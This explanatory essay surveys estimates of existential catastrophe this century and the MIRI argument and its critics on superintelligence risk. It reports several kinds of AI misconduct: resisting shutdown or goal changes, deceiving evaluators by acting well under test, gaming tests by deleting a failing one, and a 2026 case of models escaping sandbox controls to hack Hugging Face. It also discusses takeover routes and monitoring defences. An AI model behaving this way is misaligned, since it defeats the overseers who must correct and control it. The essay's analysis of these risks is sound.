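# How Likely Is an Existential Catastrophe This Century? The Case That Humanity Is Heading for an Irrecoverable Mistake, and the Case Against

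## What an existential catastrophe is and what its probability means

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such an event. Since the early 2000s, a small academic field has studied these risks, mostly focusing on dangers that people create, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its members' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century range from 1% or less to more than 50%. Some of this disagreement is real, but some comes from people quoting estimates for different events as if they were for the same one.

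### Extinction, collapse and lock-in

The standard definition of an existential catastrophe comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require the loss to be permanent. Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity would one day emerge from them.

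Extinction, the death of every human, is the clearest case, but it would be hard to cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that a disaster would have to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so he would not automatically count it as a loss if people gradually changed into some other kind of being.

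A collapse is a large and lasting loss of industry, institutions and population that leaves survivors. It is existential only if the survivors' descendants never rebuild. Bostrom expects that they would eventually rebuild even after a global nuclear war, so he asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain what would prevent recovery.

Lock-in is a state in which a regime, a set of values or an AI system keeps control indefinitely and closes off alternatives. Billions of people might live through it. In an essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, Bostrom imagines a totalitarian world government that uses ubiquitous surveillance and new kinds of mind control to prevent reform or rebellion. His 2013 paper gives another example, in which machines that aren't conscious replace people and build a rich, capable civilization that nobody is there to enjoy.

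Extinction is easy to recognize, but calling a surviving world an existential catastrophe requires a judgement about what a good future would have been. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites object that Bostrom's own picture of a good future owes much to transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their present biology, and that most people alive would probably not share it. The objection has some force because Bostrom's definition includes a world where progress permanently levels off far below the technological maximum, even if its inhabitants are content. It has little force against counting extinction or a tyranny that nobody can end.

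Greaves (2023) surveys the rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. One difficulty is whether to judge with hindsight. Suppose a world tyranny takes power and has a 5% chance of ever falling. If it does fall after a thousand years, a later historian would say that no existential catastrophe took place, because humanity never permanently lost its potential. Someone judging on the day of the takeover would say that one did, because most of the expected value of the future disappeared that day. The choice affects estimates of lock-in and collapse, but not of extinction.

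A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but, unlike an existential catastrophe, may be recoverable. Authors set different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually mean the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Covid-19 killed millions but was not an existential risk, as Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from about four years after *The Precipice*.

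The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for keeping the categories apart, in a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit's argument assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild. If they never did, the 99% war would be much closer in severity to the war that kills everyone, so any estimate of existential risk depends heavily on the odds of recovery after a collapse.

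### Probabilities for an event without precedent

No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past frequency. Bostrom therefore treats the probability as a credence, the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the available evidence. In his example, a traveller cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in a cave. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in.

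Something can be a risk in this sense even if it was physically impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. In the IEET essay, Bostrom still counts the test as perhaps the first human-made existential risk, because people at the time had some reason to fear that outcome and had to decide based on what they knew.

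A credence can also fall because the evidence has changed, even if the world hasn't. Ord gives an example from climate change. The UN's climate panel narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That made extreme warming less probable on the evidence, though the climate's actual sensitivity hadn't changed. Efforts to cut emissions, by contrast, have lowered the danger itself.

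The analysis behind an estimate may also be wrong. Suppose that a safety study puts the probability of a world-ending accident at one in a billion, that one such study in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that in a flawed case the true probability is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. I made up these numbers, but the argument is Bostrom's. It implies that extremely small estimates deserve suspicion unless the reasoning behind them is almost beyond doubt. For an estimate such as one in six, correcting hidden errors could just as easily lower the figure as raise it.

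These estimates are still uncertain. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that researchers "must fumble in the dark with what we have". But a person who refuses to state a credence still has to act as if the risk were large or small, and stating a number at least lets others see the disagreement. The number is useful only if it is given with the outcome and period it covers and any condition attached to it.

The condition is the part of a probability estimate that people most easily leave out. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue what its makers or users intend, at about one in ten over a century. He starts from roughly even odds that AI able to outdo people at almost every task will arrive in that time. Dividing 10% by 50% gives a conditional estimate of 20%, the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. Both numbers fairly represent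 Ord's view, but someone who hears the 20% without its condition will think he puts the overall risk at twice his actual estimate.

### Three famous figures

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Our final hour* (2003) that the odds were no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilization would survive to the end of the century. In an interview about the book, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he explained this as a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and said everyone was unlikely to die. Fifteen years after the book, he told Undark magazine in *On Humanity's Tenuous Future* that the end of the species was "most unlikely", though he still expected a bumpy century.

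Yet according to the introduction to the Undark interview, Rees gives humanity only a marginal chance of surviving the century, and the blurb of his book also applies the 50/50 odds to humanity. The British edition was subtitled *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. In a sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, Tickell (2003) remarked that the publishers clearly wanted to make readers' hair stand on end.

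Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe of any form within the next hundred years. This figure has also been mislabelled as the probability of extinction, in the title of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), although the article's opening uses the correct term. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord asks readers not to take his estimates as precise and says they show only the right order of magnitude. If his figure is off by up to a factor of three either way, the probability could be anywhere from one in eighteen to one in two.

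The third figure, 19%, does refer to extinction. It comes from an informal survey about disasters before 2100, filled in by participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median estimates, which often varied widely with the number of deaths specified. For all nuclear wars together, the median was 30% for at least a million dead, 10% for at least a billion dead and 1% for extinction. For the worst natural pandemic, the same three medians were 60%, 5% and 0.05%. For superintelligent AI, however, the median was 5% both for at least a billion dead and for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to leave few survivors.

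The 19% figure comes from guesses made in 2008 by people attending a conference on catastrophe. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, and if some of those stood for zero, leaving them out would have raised the medians. The attendees were also not a cross-section of scientists, and Bostrom later conceded that they might not represent wider expert opinion.

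*High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing these risks, cites the three figures together as examples of alarmingly high estimates. It labels the outcomes correctly, but the estimates support one another less than the list suggests. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so anyone who gives extinction 19% must give existential catastrophe at least that much. The median respondent in Oxford was therefore somewhat more pessimistic than Ord, even before adding any chance of permanent collapse or lock-in. Rees's odds don't set a similar minimum, because a person could think a ruinous war as likely as not, expect the survivors to rebuild, and put existential risk close to zero.

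### From a century to a year

Differences in time horizon are easier to correct. If the risk is the same every year, and *R* is the risk over a century, then the yearly risk *p* satisfies

(1 − *p*)^100 = 1 − *R*

Ord's estimate of a one in six risk this century leaves a 5/6 chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through any one year is the hundredth root of 5/6, or about 0.9982, so the yearly risk is about 0.18%. If the risk stayed at that level for ten centuries, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so a catastrophe would be probable even though most people would call the risk in a single century unlikely to materialize.

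The same arithmetic converts other estimates to risk per century. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom cites in the IEET essay, put the risk of extinction over the next five hundred years above 30%. A 30% risk over that period comes to about 7% per century, less than half of one in six. The Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction when weighing future welfare against present welfare, which Bostrom notes amounts to 9.5% over a century.

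| Estimate | Outcome | As stated | Per century, if constant | Per year, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees | Severe setback to civilization | At least 50% by 2100 | 51% | 0.7% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 19% by 2100 | 20% | 0.23% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 within 100 years | 17% | 0.18% |
| Stern Review | Extinction | 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Leslie | Extinction | Over 30% within 500 years | 7% | 0.07% |

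Assuming a constant risk simplifies the calculation, but hardly anyone in the debate believes the risk is constant. If most of the danger falls in the few decades when a new technology arrives, a constant yearly figure is far too low for those decades and too high afterwards. Ord expects the risk to fall a long way if humanity survives the present period, a view called the "time of perils" hypothesis.

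### How the worry arose

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but they nearly always left someone alive, on Earth or in an afterlife. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, call human extinction a recent idea. Most scientists did not accept that species could die out until Georges Cuvier identified the bones of mammoths and mastodons around the turn of the nineteenth century, and they did not agree on a mechanism that could kill everyone until the second half of the twentieth. The fear that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere faded soon after the 1945 test, and fear of radioactive fallout replaced it. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and scientists including Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, estimated that some 500 trillion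 people were yet to come if the population stayed steady, people lived for a hundred years and humanity lasted another ten million years. By that measure, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Sagan complained that some policymakers had dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist.

Leslie extended the subject beyond nuclear weapons in the 1990s. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined existential risk as a category and argued that putting the total risk below 25% would be misguided. Rees's book followed in 2003 and Ord's in 2020. This sequence may suggest more agreement than there is because, as Bostrom notes in the IEET essay, people who believe the risk is large are more likely to write books about it.

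In his introduction, Ord writes that humanity lacks the maturity, coordination and foresight to avoid "mistakes from which we could never recover". This combines the claim that an irrecoverable error is likely with the claim that the world is unprepared for the dangers ahead. Either could be true without the other. A badly prepared world might survive through luck or because the hazards turn out weaker than people feared, while a careful one might still face poor odds from a technology that allows no second attempt. The likelihood of a catastrophe also depends on the period considered. Ord puts the chance within a century at one in six, but writes that over the next few centuries humanity will in all likelihood permanently lose its potential unless it acts decisively to protect itself.

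## The view that disaster is the expected result of the present course

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nearly all of the danger comes from superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. They expect it to kill everyone unless people decide not to build it, a view they set out in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, and Soares is its president. Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is the default outcome.

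Their claim applies if a group builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, according to the book's central sentence, quoted in a Lawfare article. In an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), Soares compared the title to a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. In his analogy, a tree might catch the bus on the way down, but sensible passengers would stop it before debating the exact odds.

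These forecasts are also conditional. Soares, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calls everyone's death "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI with today's methods. MIRI's research leaders have put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive response soon. Soares's overall forecast is lower. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. If a strong response would prevent extinction, he must think governments will probably fail to make one in time.

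### From training to loss of control

Instead of writing a modern AI system's behaviour line by line, engineers start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). An automatic procedure adjusts each weight slightly according to whether it made the correct answer more or less likely, and repeats this billions of times. The finished system works, but nobody can predict from the weights how it will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that engineers grow AI, much as a gardener grows a plant without understanding its DNA.

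They argue that growing a system in this way does not determine what it will pursue. Training rewards behaviour, and many different drives could produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which gave humans a taste for sugar. Once people had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste but supplies no energy. An AI system that learned to win human approval might likewise have a drive that leads it to seek approval only under training conditions. With more power, it might drug people so that they express happiness, or pursue something that has little to do with human welfare.

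Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI system "wants" something when it keeps steering towards some result and works around obstacles. They expect this persistence because companies value it, since a system that gives up at the first setback cannot finish a long project. But a person who tries to switch the system off or change its goals is also an obstacle. Land, energy and materials help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would have reason to take them even if it bore people no ill will, much as people clear orangutans' forests while wishing the animals well.

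The authors suggest that a superintelligent system could pay or blackmail people to act for it, break into the computers that run infrastructure, and eventually control robots. It could also copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human takes about twenty years to reach adulthood. They don't claim to know which route it would take, but they expect it to win, just as anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, will beat a human opponent without being able to predict its moves. They also don't expect several superintelligences to protect humanity by keeping one another in check, because Yudkowsky thinks the systems could strike a bargain that leaves people with nothing.

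The argument depends mostly on the claim that training will give AI bad goals, and the evolutionary analogy only partly supports that claim. Natural selection works without foresight or inspection, while engineers choose the training data, test the system and train it again. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, has said that people will design AI's desires. La Nación's *Catastrofistas contra aceleracionistas* reports the book's reply that the history of engineering is full of brilliant optimists who rushed into problems far harder than they expected. That history is a good reason to distrust LeCun's confidence, but it doesn't show that training will fail. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that someone could finish the book without being able to explain how the training process would produce bad goals, and that the book barely discusses other safety researchers' current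 work.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject some readers' view that their conclusion comes from a pessimistic temperament. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of their book's online supplement, they say they are keener than most people on nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried than most about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. They expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They also reject the idea that being fair-minded means averaging the hopeful stories about AI with the gloomy ones. A writer could invent hundreds of stories in which the world has exactly eight whales, all purple, in two hundred years, but predicting that outcome would still be absurd unless something powerful were steering the world towards it. They think a future in which superintelligence suits human beings is a similarly narrow target.

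The point about averaging stories is fair, but LeCun and the authors disagree about whether anything is steering towards the good outcome. If training pushes a system even roughly towards what people value, a good result is much less of a coincidence than eight purple whales.

### One attempt under new conditions

When a first design is poor, engineers usually watch it fail and then fix it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that this method will fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). His main examples come from spaceflight, where engineers cannot physically reach a broken machine to repair it.

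NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in September 1992. It lost contact with the probe 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted.

NASA's engineers had learned from earlier probes and tested equipment in conditions meant to resemble space. They knew the relevant laws of physics exactly, had a good quantitative understanding of a fairly simple machine, and had spent years thinking about what could go wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the mission would have failed much earlier without these advantages. But the previous probes were different machines, and no test on Earth reproduced a slow leak over eleven months without gravity. A test predicts performance only if it resembles the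 real conditions in the respects that matter, and on a first attempt engineers may not know which respects those are.

Planning to correct mistakes later does not remove the problem, because a mistake can destroy the means of correcting it. NASA designed the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio, and in November 1982, after six years on Mars, sent it an update to look after its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Anyone who plans to retrain or switch off a misbehaving superintelligence faces the same difficulty, and the system might also resist.

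Yudkowsky uses the fall of France in 1940 to answer people who point out that AI development involves many small trials. France had only one chance to survive the war, even though its soldiers had many chances to win a skirmish. Its planners had built the Maginot Line of forts from the lessons of the previous war. They expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and more probably a week, long enough to bring up troops, but the Germans came through fast enough to win. The invasion was gradual in that German units crossed the border one after another, but the French had no time to rebuild their defences around what they had just learned.

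Yudkowsky argues that the gap between testing and reality is unavoidable with AI, because researchers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone and must then apply what they learn to systems strong enough to do so. Systems that reason well widen the gap. Such a system will recognize when it could not yet win against humans, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when strong.

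In a reply under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, added that rockets and cars don't try to work out whether they are being tested. He asked readers to imagine spacecraft software that no engineer can read. One of its variables equals 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard, and many other computations depend on it.

Yudkowsky also contrasts AI with NASA's work because a space mission begins with a design that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and the hard part is to stop surprises from spoiling it. He thinks nobody has such a design for a safe superintelligence. He compares trying to build one to releasing a contagious virus meant to stop people ageing, which he says a competent engineer would refuse to attempt, however careful the procedures.

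Irretrievability makes failure worse, but it doesn't determine how likely failure is. Both sides in a war may have only one attempt, and Germany's 1940 gamble in the Ardennes succeeded. The first crew that tried to land on the Moon also succeeded. To conclude that a single attempt will probably fail, Yudkowsky must also claim that the change in conditions will be large and that researchers understand AI too poorly to allow for it.

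### What weaker systems can teach

Most of Yudkowsky's informed critics accept that there will be a critical try, but disagree about how much people can learn before it. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training AI on human feedback, accused him of conflating the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. Yudkowsky's post makes clear that he, too, rejects the second, since he thinks people can learn a good deal from experiments, though not enough.

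Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, wrote a fuller reply under the post. He expects some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and he thinks work with less capable systems can lower that chance substantially. Researchers can study how those systems misbehave, and use them to strengthen the world's defences and to work on alignment. The benefit depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complained that Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation might fail without engaging with the best reasons for expecting it to help, and said the post had not changed his mind. The complaint seems fair when applied to this post. The space probes prove that careful preparation can fail, but we can't infer from them how often preparation for superintelligence would fail.

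In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky illustrated the gap by supposing that two dozen things change when AI becomes able to kill everyone. Researchers notice early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six for which nobody has prepared. He doubts that even two-thirds of the solutions to the foreseen problems would then work, and thinks two-thirds would be too few anyway. In a comment on the 2026 post, a defender of his view wrote that Yudkowsky thinks a single difference would probably be fatal, while optimists either expect fewer important differences or think humanity could survive more of them.

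As an invented example, if each of twenty-four independent changes has a 5% chance of causing a fatal failure, the chance of surviving them all is 0.95^24, or about 29%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of survival is about 79%. Nobody has measured the real chances, and the failures are unlikely to be independent, since one good method might deal with many problems and one hidden flaw might defeat many precautions.

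Kokotajlo adds that there may be several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any of them could go wrong. He would give a project with ordinary optimism bias about a two-thirds chance of surviving one such try, which implies a 44% chance of surviving two independent tries. After accounting for poor understanding, secrecy and, above all, the race between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80–90% if the companies continue on their present plans. His overall estimate is lower, because governments might impose good rules.

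He also describes two ways to improve the odds. Developers could make a critical try less of a *first* try by running realistic tests that the system cannot recognize as tests. They could make it less *critical* by adding layers of monitoring, so that one failure doesn't give the system control, and by offering AI systems rewards for cooperating. Interpretability, the effort to read what happens inside a network, might also expose a dangerous plan before it succeeds. A commenter on the post objected that a company that caught such a plan would carry on anyway, for fear that a rival would overtake it. Better interpretability would not answer this objection, because it concerns the company's incentives.

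Some critics think Yudkowsky overrates theory and underrates trial and error. He says he never proposed getting everything right from theory alone, and his own examples suggest that the two work together. NASA could learn from failures because its engineers understood the parts. But he concedes that metallurgists before the twentieth century developed good recipes for alloys without understanding crystal structure, so trial and error can produce reliable results without much theory. Metallurgists, however, could throw away a bad batch and start again, and their alloys didn't behave differently when inspected.

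### A few years of near-human AI

How much practice people get depends on how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. MIRI has argued that machines tend to far surpass people almost as soon as they can do a task at all. Critics objected that this is often false, and a defender of MIRI's case conceded that it was an exaggeration. Computers, for example, played chess for decades before they beat the best players.

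If AI stayed near human level for several years, huge numbers of competent AI workers would already exist when the most capable systems arrived. Some of these workers would be doing safety research, and people would have had time to see more of what goes wrong. One critic judged that a three-year period of near-human AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

Yudkowsky answers with the analogy of a city that raises a dragon from infancy. The city can learn a lot about baby dragons, but it must eventually rely on those lessons with an animal that can burn the city down. Even if the dragon takes ten years to mature instead of a day, the lessons must carry over correctly the first time. His critics reply that a change of conditions is dangerous only if it affects something relevant, and that a machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia.

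The critics' best argument is that deceptive AI systems may well appear before any that could conquer the world, since a system can deceive its makers without being that capable. Researchers who catch these early systems could test remedies on them and learn which ones still work as capabilities grow. This period would help much less if systems learned to deceive well only shortly before they could take over, or if training against deception merely taught them to hide it. The dragon analogy can't settle which of these will happen, because that depends on how deception develops in actual AI systems.

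Yudkowsky points out that current methods already fail to stop milder misbehaviour, such as deleting a failing software test instead of fixing the code, and that companies have carried on regardless. He doubts they would use an extra two years well, or that two years would be enough. But he grants that if the critics were right about the technical problem, society might be able to get the time it needed through measures less drastic than a worldwide halt.

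Someone can expect practical experience to help a lot and still think the present pace is reckless. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to take the fastest course.

### Whether a warning would help

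In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out that a smaller disaster might frighten governments into acting first, but they advise against relying on it. They think a superintelligence that could kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt and let people recover. Any warning would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and people could dispute what it meant. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence misbehaves occasionally, often in an artificial test, rather than destroying a tenth of the planet. By the time a later system does something worse, people no longer treat AI misbehavior as news.

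People might also draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed more advanced AI to defend against pandemics. The authors cite Covid-19 as a precedent. Scientists have not settled whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but the authors think the possibility alone should have ended research that makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025 they wrote that such research was continuing largely unhindered.

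They contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system does something unexpected, the authors say, its developers typically retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

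An incident in 2026 provided an early test of these predictions. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models being tested on their hacking skills bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to Muncaster's report for Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Its meaning was open to argument, as the predictions would suggest. Marcus, in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, noted that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and that the system was trying to cheat on an assignment and had not set itself any larger goal. He still thought the incident should be a wake-up call.

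Part of the reaction also fits the forecast. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open AI tools for cyber defence, and judges it to be mostly a lobbying effort. But the response in 2026 was not the "collective shrug" that, according to the forecast, had met earlier warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece for Common Dreams, recounts that in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. President Trump dismissed the idea. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the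 hack was new, which makes the reaction harder to reconcile with the claim that repeated warnings lose their force.

A bill and an appeal to slow down are still far short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Soares told Exame that international agreements tend to come quickly in a crisis, which sounds more hopeful than the lesson he and Yudkowsky draw from Covid-19. Their supplement suggests how both could be true. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks as their opportunity, even though that government was largely unrelated to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in several governments already wanted a ban and had prepared for it.

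## The view that the risk is high but humanity can get through

Yudkowsky and Soares think only a halt can save humanity from superintelligence. Other researchers take the danger seriously but doubt that disaster is the default outcome. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe between several percent and about half, and think people can reduce it. Ord, the best known of them, puts it at one in six. Chivers, reviewing Ord's *The Precipice* in the Spectator, still found him "cautiously" optimistic.

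In his 2002 paper, Bostrom put the risk of existential catastrophe at no less than 25% and thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit, while Ord's one in six covers a single century. Aird (2020) records in a public database of such estimates that Ord also gives humanity about even odds of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. That allows for an all-time risk well above 25%, so the two may hardly have disagreed. By 2013 Bostrom was describing 10–20% as a typical estimate for this century among people who had studied the question.

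Estimates for AI alone cover most of the range. Among AI safety researchers in 2020, Buck Shlegeris gave 50% and Rohin Shah gave about 5%, which he later seems to have raised to about 9%. Shah put the risk at about 70% if AI's abilities jumped suddenly, though with far less confidence. Aird warns that many of the people in the database had seen one another's estimates, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported in September that a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone by 2030 above 10%. In 2020 Ord estimated about as much risk from AI over a century as this researcher did over about four years.

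### Ord's estimates, hazard by hazard

Ord's figures are for the hundred years from 2020.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
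| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

The entries add up to about 19%. Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because it counts twice any century in which two of these disasters would have struck. If the hazards are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

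0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

That leaves a risk of about 18%, which is close to one in six given how rough the figures are. The total is lower if the hazards tend to occur together, because a badly governed world would be exposed to several at once, but it can't fall below the 10% for AI.

AI accounts for just over half of the sum, and the two catch-all categories for more than a quarter. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, the "other" category covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Without the two catch-alls, the total would be about 13%. Some allowance for unforeseen risks is reasonable, since nobody in 1920 would have listed nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence on whether it should be one in 30 or one in 300.

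Even the AI entry is ambiguous. Ord mostly describes a system that seizes control of the future. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a world that AI runs, but doesn't say whether his one-in-ten estimate includes them. If it doesn't, his full estimate for AI must be higher.

Ord gets the nuclear entry by multiplying a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. This understates how much war matters to his view, because he guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. That is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times the entry for nuclear war. Countries at war, or afraid of it, may rush dangerous technologies and stop cooperating on the other hazards. He also guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points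 by straining international relations.

Ord's figures already allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and he says they would have been substantially higher otherwise. He describes humanity as heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but probably removing one before pulling the trigger. Two bullets in six chambers would make the risk one in three. That is a better figure to compare with MIRI's forecast of more than 90%, because MIRI assumes that governments make no aggressive response. The two views are still far apart, but the usual comparison of one in six with 90% exaggerates the difference.

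### How Ord's view has moved

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed four of the hazards. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios. That path was well below the worst scenario, on which many of the direst predictions were based.

He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026 and could not be renewed again. A foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had also withdrawn. The prospect of larger arsenals mattered to his estimate, which he kept low partly because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with the existing weapons to cause extinction.

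He saw large changes on pandemics and AI, but no clear direction. Scientists had produced several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two, yet Britain and America then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Companies were racing to build more powerful AI, while governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He gave no new estimates. Most of the old ones were rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had changed by that much.

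Two of the reasons for reassurance he gave in 2024 have since weakened. He had noted that language models, which learn by predicting text, were not inherently agents pursuing goals, and that their abilities might level off near those of the people whose writing they learned from. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said that developers had added training by trial and reward, which had helped the systems surpass human level in coding and mathematics and had made them behave more like agents, sometimes deceptive ones. He now called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative" than when he wrote the book, and thought AI posed the greatest risk of any hazard this decade.

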